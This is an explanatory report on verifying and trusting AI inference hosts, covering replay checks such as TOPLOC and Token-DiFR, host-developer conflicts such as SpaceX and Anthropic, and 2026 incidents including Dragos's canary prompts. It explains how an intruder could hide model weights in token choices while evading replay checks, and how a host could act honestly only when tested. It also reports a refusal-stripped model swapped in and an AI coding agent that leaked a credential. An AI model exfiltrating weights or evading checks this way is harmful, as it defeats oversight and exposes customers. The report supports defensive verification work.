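A checker who has the weights can do better by running the model again on the prompt and the finished reply. Accelerators can process all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel, as they do with a prompt, so checking a reply this way is much faster than generating it.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host save a small fingerprint of its calculation. For every 32 new tokens, the host records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden state and packs them into 258 bytes. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. The checker recalculates those numbers and allows for small rounding differences.

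In the team's tests, the method detected every change of model and every altered system prompt, with no false alarms. One hidden prompt told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, and another told it to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty. The checker rejected a calculation if more than 38 of the 128 values had the wrong exponent. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatches, while the altered prompts produced at least 67. The team expects small prompt edits or slight retraining to be much harder to detect, and found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit calculation.

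TOPLOC also cannot prove that the right model wrote the reply. A host could have a small model write the text, then run the large model over it once to make valid fingerprints. This would still cost the host less than having the large model write the reply.

Karvonen and colleagues close that gap by also checking the random choices. Sampling software usually gets its random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. For each possible next token *i*, the software calculates

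*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the random number. It then picks the token with the highest *z*. Suppose the model scores "cat" at 2.0 and "dog" at 1.8, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the reply should say "dog". If the host returned "cat", the checker records a gap of 0.2. A few small gaps are normal, and the checker averages them over many tokens to see whether they are too large or too frequent.

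The team tested the method, Token-DiFR, on three open models, including Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion weights. On honest hardware, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For Qwen3-30B, they built the honest baseline from several kinds of hardware and limited false alarms to 1%. They could detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly with 1,000 tokens, and 8-bit compression of the key-value cache as reliably with 10,000. Their standard score could not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 even with 10,000 tokens, because the differences between honest machines hid it. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the rise.

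Choosing a baseline partly means judging what counts as honest. One widely used inference program ran Qwen3-30B correctly but produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit cache compression. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. If they had included it, a host could have compressed its cache with less risk of detection.

They also checked five commercial services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq and SiliconFlow gave results consistent with what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Like the 2024 audit, the results show undisclosed differences but do not establish that anyone cheated.

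Any user of an open model can do a replay check, but for a closed model such as Claude, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can do one. The checker also needs the seed and the exact sampling method, which a model service may not reveal. The check must use the reply the user received, because if a host rewrites replies after the inference software logs them, the logged versions will still pass.

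### Behaving well only when tested

A host can also try to recognize tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that keeps a list of well-known benchmark questions, answers those with the real model and answers everything else with a cheaper one. The provider could also substitute less often when the same prompt keeps arriving, as it would in a statistical test. The audit of the five Llama services has a similar weakness. It set the temperature to zero to avoid needing a seed, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. Ordinary users rarely choose that setting, so a dishonest host could serve the real model only at temperature zero.

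The remedy is to check ordinary requests, chosen at random after the host has answered them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC this way while training a model on many contributors' computers. The project rewards valid work and penalizes invalid work, and contributors do not know which pieces it will check.

Random checks work well against widespread tampering but badly against tampering aimed at a few people. If a host alters 1% of replies and the checker can recognize an altered reply, replaying 300 random replies gives a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if a host alters 100 replies out of a billion, all to one company, a developer that replays a million random replies has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The company could check all its own replies, but only with the weights or the developer's help.

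Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on a service's output reliably catches a determined cheat. They favor attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which code is running. Cryptographic proofs of each calculation could also cover every reply, but they are too slow for large models.

### Weights hidden in replies

Replay can also expose one way of stealing a model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who controls an inference server but can only get data out through the model's replies. When two words would fit equally well, the intruder's software could pick one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. The replies would still read normally, and an accomplice could collect them and decode the weights.

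Stealing a model's weights by hiding them in its replies would be slow. At one hidden bit per token, a one-terabyte model would take 8 trillion tokens, or about 18 days for a service that produces 5 million tokens a second. The proposed defense regenerates replies with the known seed and looks for tokens the model should not have chosen. To avoid detection, an intruder has to hide bits only in the few places where uncompromised machines might produce different tokens, which makes the theft even slower and gives the developer more time to respond.

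The method does nothing against a host that copies the weights straight from memory or one that only reads prompts. Neither host needs to put anything in the replies, so every reply would pass.

### What the model can tell

The model cannot easily notice any of this because it receives only tokens and cannot inspect the memory that holds its weights or the hypervisor underneath. A stolen copy given the same prompt would do the same calculation. A model that can run commands might look up the name of its machine or cloud provider, but the host can falsify the answers.

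Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. It should not resort to deception, sabotage or copying itself elsewhere. A thief can make this guidance useless by keeping any sign of the theft out of the prompts, or by retraining the model to ignore the guidance.

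## What happens when the host competes with the model's developer?

Unlike a host that sells no model of its own, a host with a rival model has a product it could improve with a customer's secrets, from the weights to the billing records. Competition also gives it reasons to use powers that don't require spying, such as deciding who gets scarce chips and when a contract ends.

### Where the interests clash

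Copying the model would hurt the developer most, but a host could not easily sell the copy, because different models leave different statistical patterns in their replies and a suspicious developer could compare the two products. Using the copy privately would be safer for the host. Its engineers could study the architecture, probe the copy for weaknesses or have it write training material for their own model. Security specialists disagree about how likely a host is to do this.

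Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. Any customer can attempt it by buying answers, though developers generally forbid it and look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. The host of a model service doesn't need an account, because every answer passes through its software. If the service produces 5 million tokens a second, the host could collect 432 billion a day. It could also collect the hidden reasoning, which developers withhold partly to keep rivals from training on it. The host could learn from the prompts which tasks customers pay for and where the model fails them.

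A host learns about a developer's plans and costs through ordinary business. If a developer orders 50,000 extra accelerators for March, the host's sales staff can guess that a launch is coming. If they tell the host's own model team, that team could release its model earlier. A host that can estimate what each answer costs the developer can also estimate how low to set its own price so that the developer would lose money by matching it.

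When chips run short, a host has to choose between its customers' needs and its own. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported. Hosts routinely make such choices. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that the company's Azure cloud would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs Microsoft had recently installed. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research.

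A host also makes more profit on each answer from a model it owns than from one it only distributes, a distinction that SemiAnalysis draws. In an invented example, a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $4 in computing. A host that owns the model keeps $6. If it has to pay half the price to an outside developer, it keeps $1. A host with a limited number of chips would therefore rather use them to run its own model, provided customers want that model as much.

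A host's threat to withdraw service can work even if the host never carries it out. A developer that might lose access to its machines in three months may hesitate to undercut the host's prices or complain about the host to a regulator.

Confidential computing and similar barriers could make it harder for a host to copy a model's weights and answers, but they don't prevent the host from reading purchase orders, putting its own products first or ending a lease.

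### SpaceX and Anthropic

Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns xAI, which develops Grok and is now called SpaceXAI. Before SpaceX became Anthropic's host, Musk was one of Anthropic's harshest critics. In September 2025 he wrote that winning had never been a possible outcome for Anthropic, and in February 2026 he accused it of stealing training data on a massive scale. 新智元's *我看错了Anthropic！骂了大半年，马斯克突然改口* (2026) lists these attacks, and its title quotes his later admission that he had misjudged the company.

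Three months later, the two companies signed a lease that solved a problem for each. Anthropic had too few chips and was limiting customers' use. It had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, according to remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was struggling to use its Colossus 1 data center. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. Tom's Hardware explains that a mix of chip generations is bad for training, in which all the chips must keep in step, but acceptable for inference. SpaceX told investors that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals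 Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

The published terms changed several times in 2026:

| Date | Where the terms appeared | Price | When either side may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| May 28 | Musk's post on X | Not given | On 90 days' notice, after 180 days |
| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after three months |
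| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | On 90 days' notice, after periods that end in January 2027 (one agreement) and March 2027 (the other) |

Willison quoted the May prospectus, Gizmodo reported Musk's post, and Cape Fear Advisors compared the two later filings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the full value of the original agreement in its headline, but either company could have ended the agreement after Anthropic had paid a small part of that. The same is true of the $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the two agreements could end as early as April and May 2027 under the October terms. The amendments still helped Anthropic in one respect by moving the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027.

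Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short contract term, which SpaceX soon also used to justify not publishing its agreements with Anthropic. US securities rules require a company to publish any contract on which its business substantially Depends. When Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked about the agreements, SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that its business did not depend on them. They argued that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX could easily rent the machines to someone else or use them for its own models. SpaceX therefore did not file the agreements, and outsiders know only the terms the two companies chose to summarize.

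In May, Musk wrote that SpaceX had kept a right to take its machines back if Claude did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was missing from the press release, and the summaries above do not settle whether the contract contains it. If it does, SpaceX might be able to withdraw service without waiting for the notice period. If it does not, SpaceX did not have the right Musk described. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called the condition a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

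Musk later gave Anthropic both a warning and reassurances. Jain's *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* (2026) reported that on May 28 he said SpaceX might take the machines back if computing capacity became "super tight". But *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026) quotes a post in which he promised the company a "reasonable off-ramp". In July, a user on X suggested that Musk could destroy Anthropic by cutting it off, now that SpaceX had a strong model of its own. Musk answered that he would never cut off a competitor in a way that seriously hurt it. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克对这家公司态度大变，称搞垮它不是我的风格* (2026), he pointed out that Tesla had opened its charging network to other carmakers and that SpaceX launched rivals' satellites on fair terms. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported that he also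 admitted he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic.

In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting computing capacity from SpaceX in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). The article also notes that SpaceX could use the machines for Grok.

None of these posts binds SpaceX the way a contract would. Under the published terms, neither side can give notice before January 2027, so the promise of a gentle exit is still untested. A withdrawal would be expensive for Anthropic but probably not fatal. The user on X was wrong to say that Anthropic relied entirely on SpaceX. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, slightly more than the maximum under the SpaceX agreements, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss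 on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

The cost of finding other machines quickly is easier to see. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lost $567 million from operations. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion accounting charge and to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.03 billion in the same quarter. That is close to what Anthropic spent on short-term computing, which suggests that most of the expensive capacity was SpaceX's. If so, Anthropic is already paying extra for an arrangement that either side can end quickly.

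### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The three big clouds have closer and older ties to the developers they host, and each has invested in at least one of them.

| Host | Its own models | Ties to Anthropic | Ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | Investor, host and reseller | Investor, host and reseller |
| Google | Gemini | Investor, host and reseller | Reseller since October 2026; no known stake |
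| Microsoft | MAI | Investor, host and reseller | Investor, host and reseller |

When a cloud host invests in a developer, the developer often agrees to buy computing power from the host, so part of the money goes back to the host. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones.

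Amazon has the most balanced position of the three. Its Nova models are less prominent than Claude or OpenAI's models, so it would gain less than Google would by weakening Anthropic to favor its own models. But Anthropic and OpenAI each have to trust Amazon not to pass their confidential information to the other.

Among the cloud hosts, Google has the strongest model of its own, so it has the most obvious use for a rival's secrets. It owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or board seats, according to legal filings that The New York Times obtained in 2025. Google also designs the TPUs that Anthropic uses for part of its work. Engineers who help a customer speed up a model on a new chip can learn a lot about that model's structure, with the customer's full consent.

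Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how a partner can become a rival. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and for years supplied nearly all of its computing power. In 2024, Microsoft's annual report listed OpenAI among its competitors. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. Its license to OpenAI's models already gives it legal access to much of what another host would have to steal. By late 2025, Microsoft was also selling Claude, which competes with OpenAI's models.

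These investors have less formal control over Anthropic than their spending might suggest. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held primarily by "strategic business partners", that carries no votes except where the law requires them. A host with these shares cannot vote to change Anthropic's prices or replace its directors. However, Anthropic's warning that its hosts might "gain insight" into its business applies whatever kind of shares they own, because they would gain that insight as suppliers.

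Anthropic has tried to protect itself by spreading its work across cloud hosts, but most of its cloud commitments are still to competitors. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceX, about 82% of its cloud commitments of at least $475 billion. The prospectus also lists Google and Amazon as sources of up to $20 billion and $15 billion, respectively, in infrastructure financing.

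### What competition authorities found

The most direct inquiry into these arrangements came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which in January 2024 ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. Palazzolo, Holmes and Heeter reported in *Anthropic’s Antitrust Advantage* that FTC officials wanted to know what role the cloud companies played in Anthropic and OpenAI.

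In January 2025, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had received equity and some revenue-sharing rights in their deals with AI developers, and in some cases consultation rights, a degree of control, or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for others to get, make it harder for developers to change hosts, and give the cloud companies "sensitive technical and business information" that competitors lack.

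The staff described hosts' access to developers' information but did not find that any host had misused it. A developer may have agreed to share the information, for instance when it designs a chip with the host. The study predates Anthropic's lease with SpaceX and Amazon's investment in OpenAI. All five commissioners voted to let the staff publish the report, although two disagreed with parts of it.

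Later cases mostly dealt with who controls a developer or how easily customers can switch clouds. In the case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted to force Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments. Anthropic had argued that losing Google's backing would hurt it. A developer may therefore want to keep a rival's investment even when it creates a conflict of interest.

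Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and Microsoft's with OpenAI in 2025, and decided that none of them qualified for a merger investigation. It concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In July 2025, the authority finished a separate study of the cloud market and recommended considering special regulation of Amazon and Microsoft. Its main concerns were fees for moving data out of a cloud, technical obstacles to switching, and Microsoft's software licenses.

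The European Commission began two investigations in November 2025 to decide whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for dominant online platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year. The investigations could matter more to AI developers than the merger reviews, because the law forbids a designated platform from competing with its business customers by using their non-public data, including data from the customers' own users.

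### Amazon and its marketplace sellers

That rule originated in a dispute over Amazon's online shop, which offers goods from independent sellers alongside Amazon's own. To run the shop, Amazon has to know what each seller sells, at what price and how quickly. In 2020, the European Commission set out a preliminary view that Amazon fed this information into its retail business's automated systems and used it to choose what to stock and what to charge. The Commission argued that Amazon could avoid the normal risks of retail by letting the sellers discover what customers wanted. That year, The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used sellers' data to develop Amazon's own-brand products, although company policy forbade using data on individual sellers.

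Amazon disputed the Commission's view but settled the case in December 2022, and the Commission never made a final finding that Amazon had broken competition law. Amazon promised that for five years it would not use sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business or for its own-brand products. The promise covers aggregate data as well as data on individual sellers, and it applies to use by automated systems as well as by employees. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual revenue for breaking the promise, without having to prove that it broke competition law.

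An AI host that handles a developer's traffic figures, orders and customer lists is in a similar position to Amazon. It needs the information to provide the service, and its own competing division would find it useful. Promising to hide individual customers' details would not solve the problem, because totals are enough to do harm. The developer also cannot see who at the host reads this information, just as a seller could not see into Amazon's retail department. Encryption would not reveal this, but a trustee with access to the host's staff and systems could check it.

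The comparison with Amazon fits prompts and weights less well. Amazon could use sales figures to see which product might succeed, but it still had to make or buy that product, whereas a host that copied a model's weights would already have the product. But a host does not need to read weights or prompts to bill for its machines, so it can keep operating with technical barriers around them, while Amazon could hardly have run its shop without seeing what people bought.

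The parties' bargaining power also differs. Many marketplace sellers are small businesses with no comparable outlet. Anthropic and OpenAI are very large customers with several hosts each, and they can negotiate terms that small sellers cannot. The Commission also based its case on Amazon's dominance of online marketplaces in France and Germany. A new host such as SpaceX is far from dominant in cloud computing, so the same legal theory might not apply to it.

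### What holds a rival host back

Hosting can earn a company more than its own models do. SpaceX's largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month until June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, Kowalski reported in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

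Udinmwen wrote in November that Anthropic and Google already brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. For the third quarter, this would be true only if Google had paid more than about $2.26 billion, roughly four-fifths of its full rate. It should become true once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Anthropic would then pay about $9.3 billion a quarter and Google $2.8 billion, together at least 56% of the total if SpaceX's other revenue stays near its third-quarter level. The money has already led SpaceX, which is short of chips, to favor these rivals over its own products. Musk sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine and warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired.

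How strongly revenue deters misconduct depends on the chance of getting caught. A host that cares only about money would misuse its access if

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is what it would gain, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what exposure would cost. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent comes to about $37 billion a year. If exposure cost SpaceX one year's rent and was 10% likely, the expected loss would be $3.7 billion, probably enough to make a stolen model a bad bargain. At 1% it would be $370 million. SpaceX also told regulators that it could easily rent the machines to someone else. If that took three months, it would lose about $9.3 billion in rent, and a 1% chance of that comes to only $93 million. The shortage that makes Anthropic's business so valuable also makes Anthropic easier to replace.

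The calculation leaves out how other customers would react. A host caught copying one customer's model would alarm the rest, which for Amazon, Google and Microsoft include banks, hospitals and governments. Netflix has run on Amazon's cloud for years while competing with Amazon's Prime Video. But in 2017, The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart, another Amazon competitor, had told some of its technology suppliers not to use Amazon's cloud for work they did for Walmart. A host's concern for its reputation protects customers best against acts that people would hear about, and less against acts that leave little evidence, such as a planner glancing at a developer's orders before setting a price.

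Equity gives a host a reason to want the developer to do well. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion. A theft that damaged the company would also damage the investments of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a minority stake reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. If a host that owns 14% of a developer diverts a dollar of the developer's profit to itself, it loses 14 cents as a shareholder and still gains 86 cents overall. A host that owns 27% gains 73 cents. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, so it lacks even this restraint.

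The developer can retaliate as well. The big clouds are customers of Anthropic and earn money by reselling Claude. In January 2026, before the lease, Musk complained that Anthropic had cut xAI's engineers off from Claude's newest coding features. A host whose programmers rely on a rival's model could lose access to it if the relationship turns hostile.

Long contracts make such a break harder for both sides. They protect a developer from sudden withdrawal by its host, but Anthropic owes much of the money it has pledged to its hosts whether or not it uses their machines. If it stopped trusting a host and moved its models elsewhere, it could still have to pay. By contrast, the SpaceX agreements let Anthropic leave within months from early 2027 if it suspects misconduct, but they also let SpaceX make it leave just as quickly.

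## Has a host's access been misused so far?

Intruders have broken into several AI hosts and read customers' prompts, and some small resellers have collected prompts on purpose. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a major cloud host copying a customer's weights or secretly altering a hosted model for its own benefit. Most of the evidence comes from the second half of 2026 and concerns smaller hosts that serve open models. Anyone can download those models' weights, so nearly all known thefts are of prompts.

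### Two million prompts with bait in them

In the largest study, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that they found three breached hosts, other thefts of prompts, and companies that ignored zero-data-retention settings.

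Security researchers call such bait a canary. Some of the canaries were web links or passwords, and others were working login keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The keys belonged to empty accounts that recorded every action, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. If Dragos puts a key in only one prompt, sends it to one host, and someone later tries to log in with that key, Dragos can look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting. Nobody could have guessed the key, so a person or a program must have read that prompt or a copy of it.

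To find out which companies a prompt had passed through, the researchers included in each request a link to an image on a Dragos server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its address. The researchers also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps the error it receives in its own error message, so the final message showed the whole chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

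This method detects misuse only when someone tries a planted credential. It works well against an intruder who wants credentials. If Dragos has planted 200 keys and an intruder tries a random 1% of the keys they find, the chance that they try at least one planted key is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the method can't detect someone who reads contracts and ignores the credentials, or a host that trains its own model on the prompts, copies the weights or rewrites the replies, so three is only a minimum for the number of breaches.

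An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a used key, because a search tool or security scanner may have extracted the link and opened it automatically. A login with a stolen key, followed by an attempt to create new accounts, is much harder to explain innocently.

### Break-ins at AI hosts

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew about theirs until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one host during a few short periods in late October, and the intruder stole every request, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred from the rejected requests that the intruder was copying traffic as it arrived.

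The intruder tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access, making tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Dragos thinks one attacker had access to two of the hosts at once, because someone used secrets from both at almost the same time from a single rented server. The hosts were processing real customers' prompts alongside the bait, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

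In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. That setting cannot stop an intruder who copies a prompt before the host answers it.

Two more hosts reported break-ins in November. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who used a flaw in its inference software to run code on one of its servers. On November 8, the intruder could have watched the server process requests, including some that customers sent in a confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, including their chat histories.

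The other host, Prime Intellect, had an intruder who changed the model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* explains that for about 53 hours, some customers who requested this open model got replies from an "abliterated" copy, which someone had modified to remove its refusals. Prime Intellect later tested the copy on three sets of harmful requests:

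| Test | Requests the original refused | Requests the copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The copy did as well as the original on two tests of ability, so a customer who checked only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the swap. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any prompts. It told customers to review the replies they had received if they relied on the model's refusals. A dishonest host could make the same swap without breaking in.

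### Leaks without a break-in

The clearest case of deliberate misuse in the Dragos study involved small resellers. On one online marketplace for AI models, each request goes to the lowest-priced seller. Some sellers set very low prices and logged the prompts they received. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and may not have run any models themselves. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and made login attempts by hand. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, notes that some of the marketplace's cheap capacity came from stolen keys to other services.

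Customers could end up on this marketplace without choosing it, because a separate router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator told Dragos that this had stopped. Dragos also found a seller that altered the model's instructions by adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI developer, which it did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to American hosts that resell the developer's models, so at least part of those prompts was reaching the developer.

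In one case, someone posted a secret link from a prompt that Dragos had sent 24 days earlier in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the company only the link's first eight characters, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A log containing only the links would also explain the post. Either way, someone had kept at least part of the prompt for those 24 days.

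The Chinese developer MiniMax later described a mechanism that could produce this pattern, although Dragos has not said whether MiniMax is the company it meant. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked for zero data retention. The monitoring stored the links in logs and opened some of them. MiniMax switched the mechanism off where it had found it and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign that prompts or replies had reached outsiders. If this account is right, the cause was careless monitoring rather than spying. Customers could still have been harmed, because anyone who has a private link may be able to open the document behind it.

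Large American companies did this too. One was still opening a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent its search service a single request. A search service may need to open a link to answer a question, but that doesn't explain why it would keep opening the link for months.

### What OpenRouter and the hosts did next

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on November 22 that it had removed three hosts from its router and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one host. Some of these withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter notified customers who might have been affected and said the research had not shown any breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continually, and it will require evidence from hosts before restoring any endpoint's status.

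OpenRouter did not name the three hosts. Miller (2026) wrote in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, citing a post on X. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether the three removed hosts were the three breached ones.

Some of the companies involved have given their own explanations:

| Company | What it says happened | Requests affected | Type of failure |
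|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential that unlocked a collection of stored prompts | Three open models, mostly on four days in June and July | Careless handling, then theft |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked its full protections | One DeepSeek model, through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 | Intrusion |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests on to MiniMax | Some requests for MiniMax models | Careless routing |
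| MiniMax | Security monitoring stored and opened links | Some forwarded requests | Careless logging |

Together AI had collected the prompts for software testing and kept them in a private online store. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reported that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. The thief did not have to break into the servers that ran the models. Cornelißen wrote that Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts. The company had passed every test in the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues, but that audit only checked whether hosts were serving the right model, so a host could pass it while protecting prompts poorly.

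Phala sells confidential computing, but Miller found that the breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told customers to assume that any password or other secret they had sent to three of those models had been exposed.

### Weak barriers between customers

An intruder may only need to rent a machine from a host to attack it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026 on 32 clusters, or groups of connected servers, at 25 cloud companies that specialize in AI. The firm checked for wrong settings and for flaws that other researchers had already published, some more than three years earlier.

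The worst case involved a host that ran several customers' work under shared management software. Some of the cluster's software was more than two years out of date, and the settings that should have kept customers apart were wrong. In one afternoon, the team built an attack that let one customer run programs in another's area. They demonstrated it on a second account of their own. A well-known company that sold access to open models through OpenRouter was also a customer on the same machines. Anyone who rented space there could have read that company's prompts and perhaps changed its replies. Changed replies are particularly dangerous for programmers whose AI agents run commands automatically, because an attacker could insert a command.

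At another host, the dashboard where customers viewed their activity used one access key that could read every customer's logs, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. With this key, a customer could see the kind of metadata a host normally sees about all its customers, including chip use, project names and the number of requests each model had served.

A third host had misconfigured its internal network, which let the testers list 532 machine names and network addresses, some belonging to other customers. On another cluster, a single key held by the host gave administrator access to every machine. Hosts often need such access for repairs, but anyone who steals the key gets it too.

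Nanos and colleagues showed what an attacker could have done, but they did not show that anyone had done it to real customers. They did not name the hosts with the most serious flaws or say how many of the 25 had each one, so readers can't tell from their results how common these failures are. Before SemiAnalysis's 90-day deadline, every host had either fixed the flaws or confirmed in writing that it was fixing them. Nanos and colleagues write that the leading AI developers have good reason to rent bare servers, and that these developers generally allow the host's staff only read-only access. This restriction does more to stop staff from tampering than to stop them from reading.

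### The key stolen from Microsoft

Large, established hosts can lose control of their access too. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a Microsoft key for signing login tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. The key let them forge tokens and open email accounts without a password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software also let the key work for company and government accounts.

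The hackers got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major hacks, concluded in its 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, and it never established how or when the hackers had obtained the key they used.

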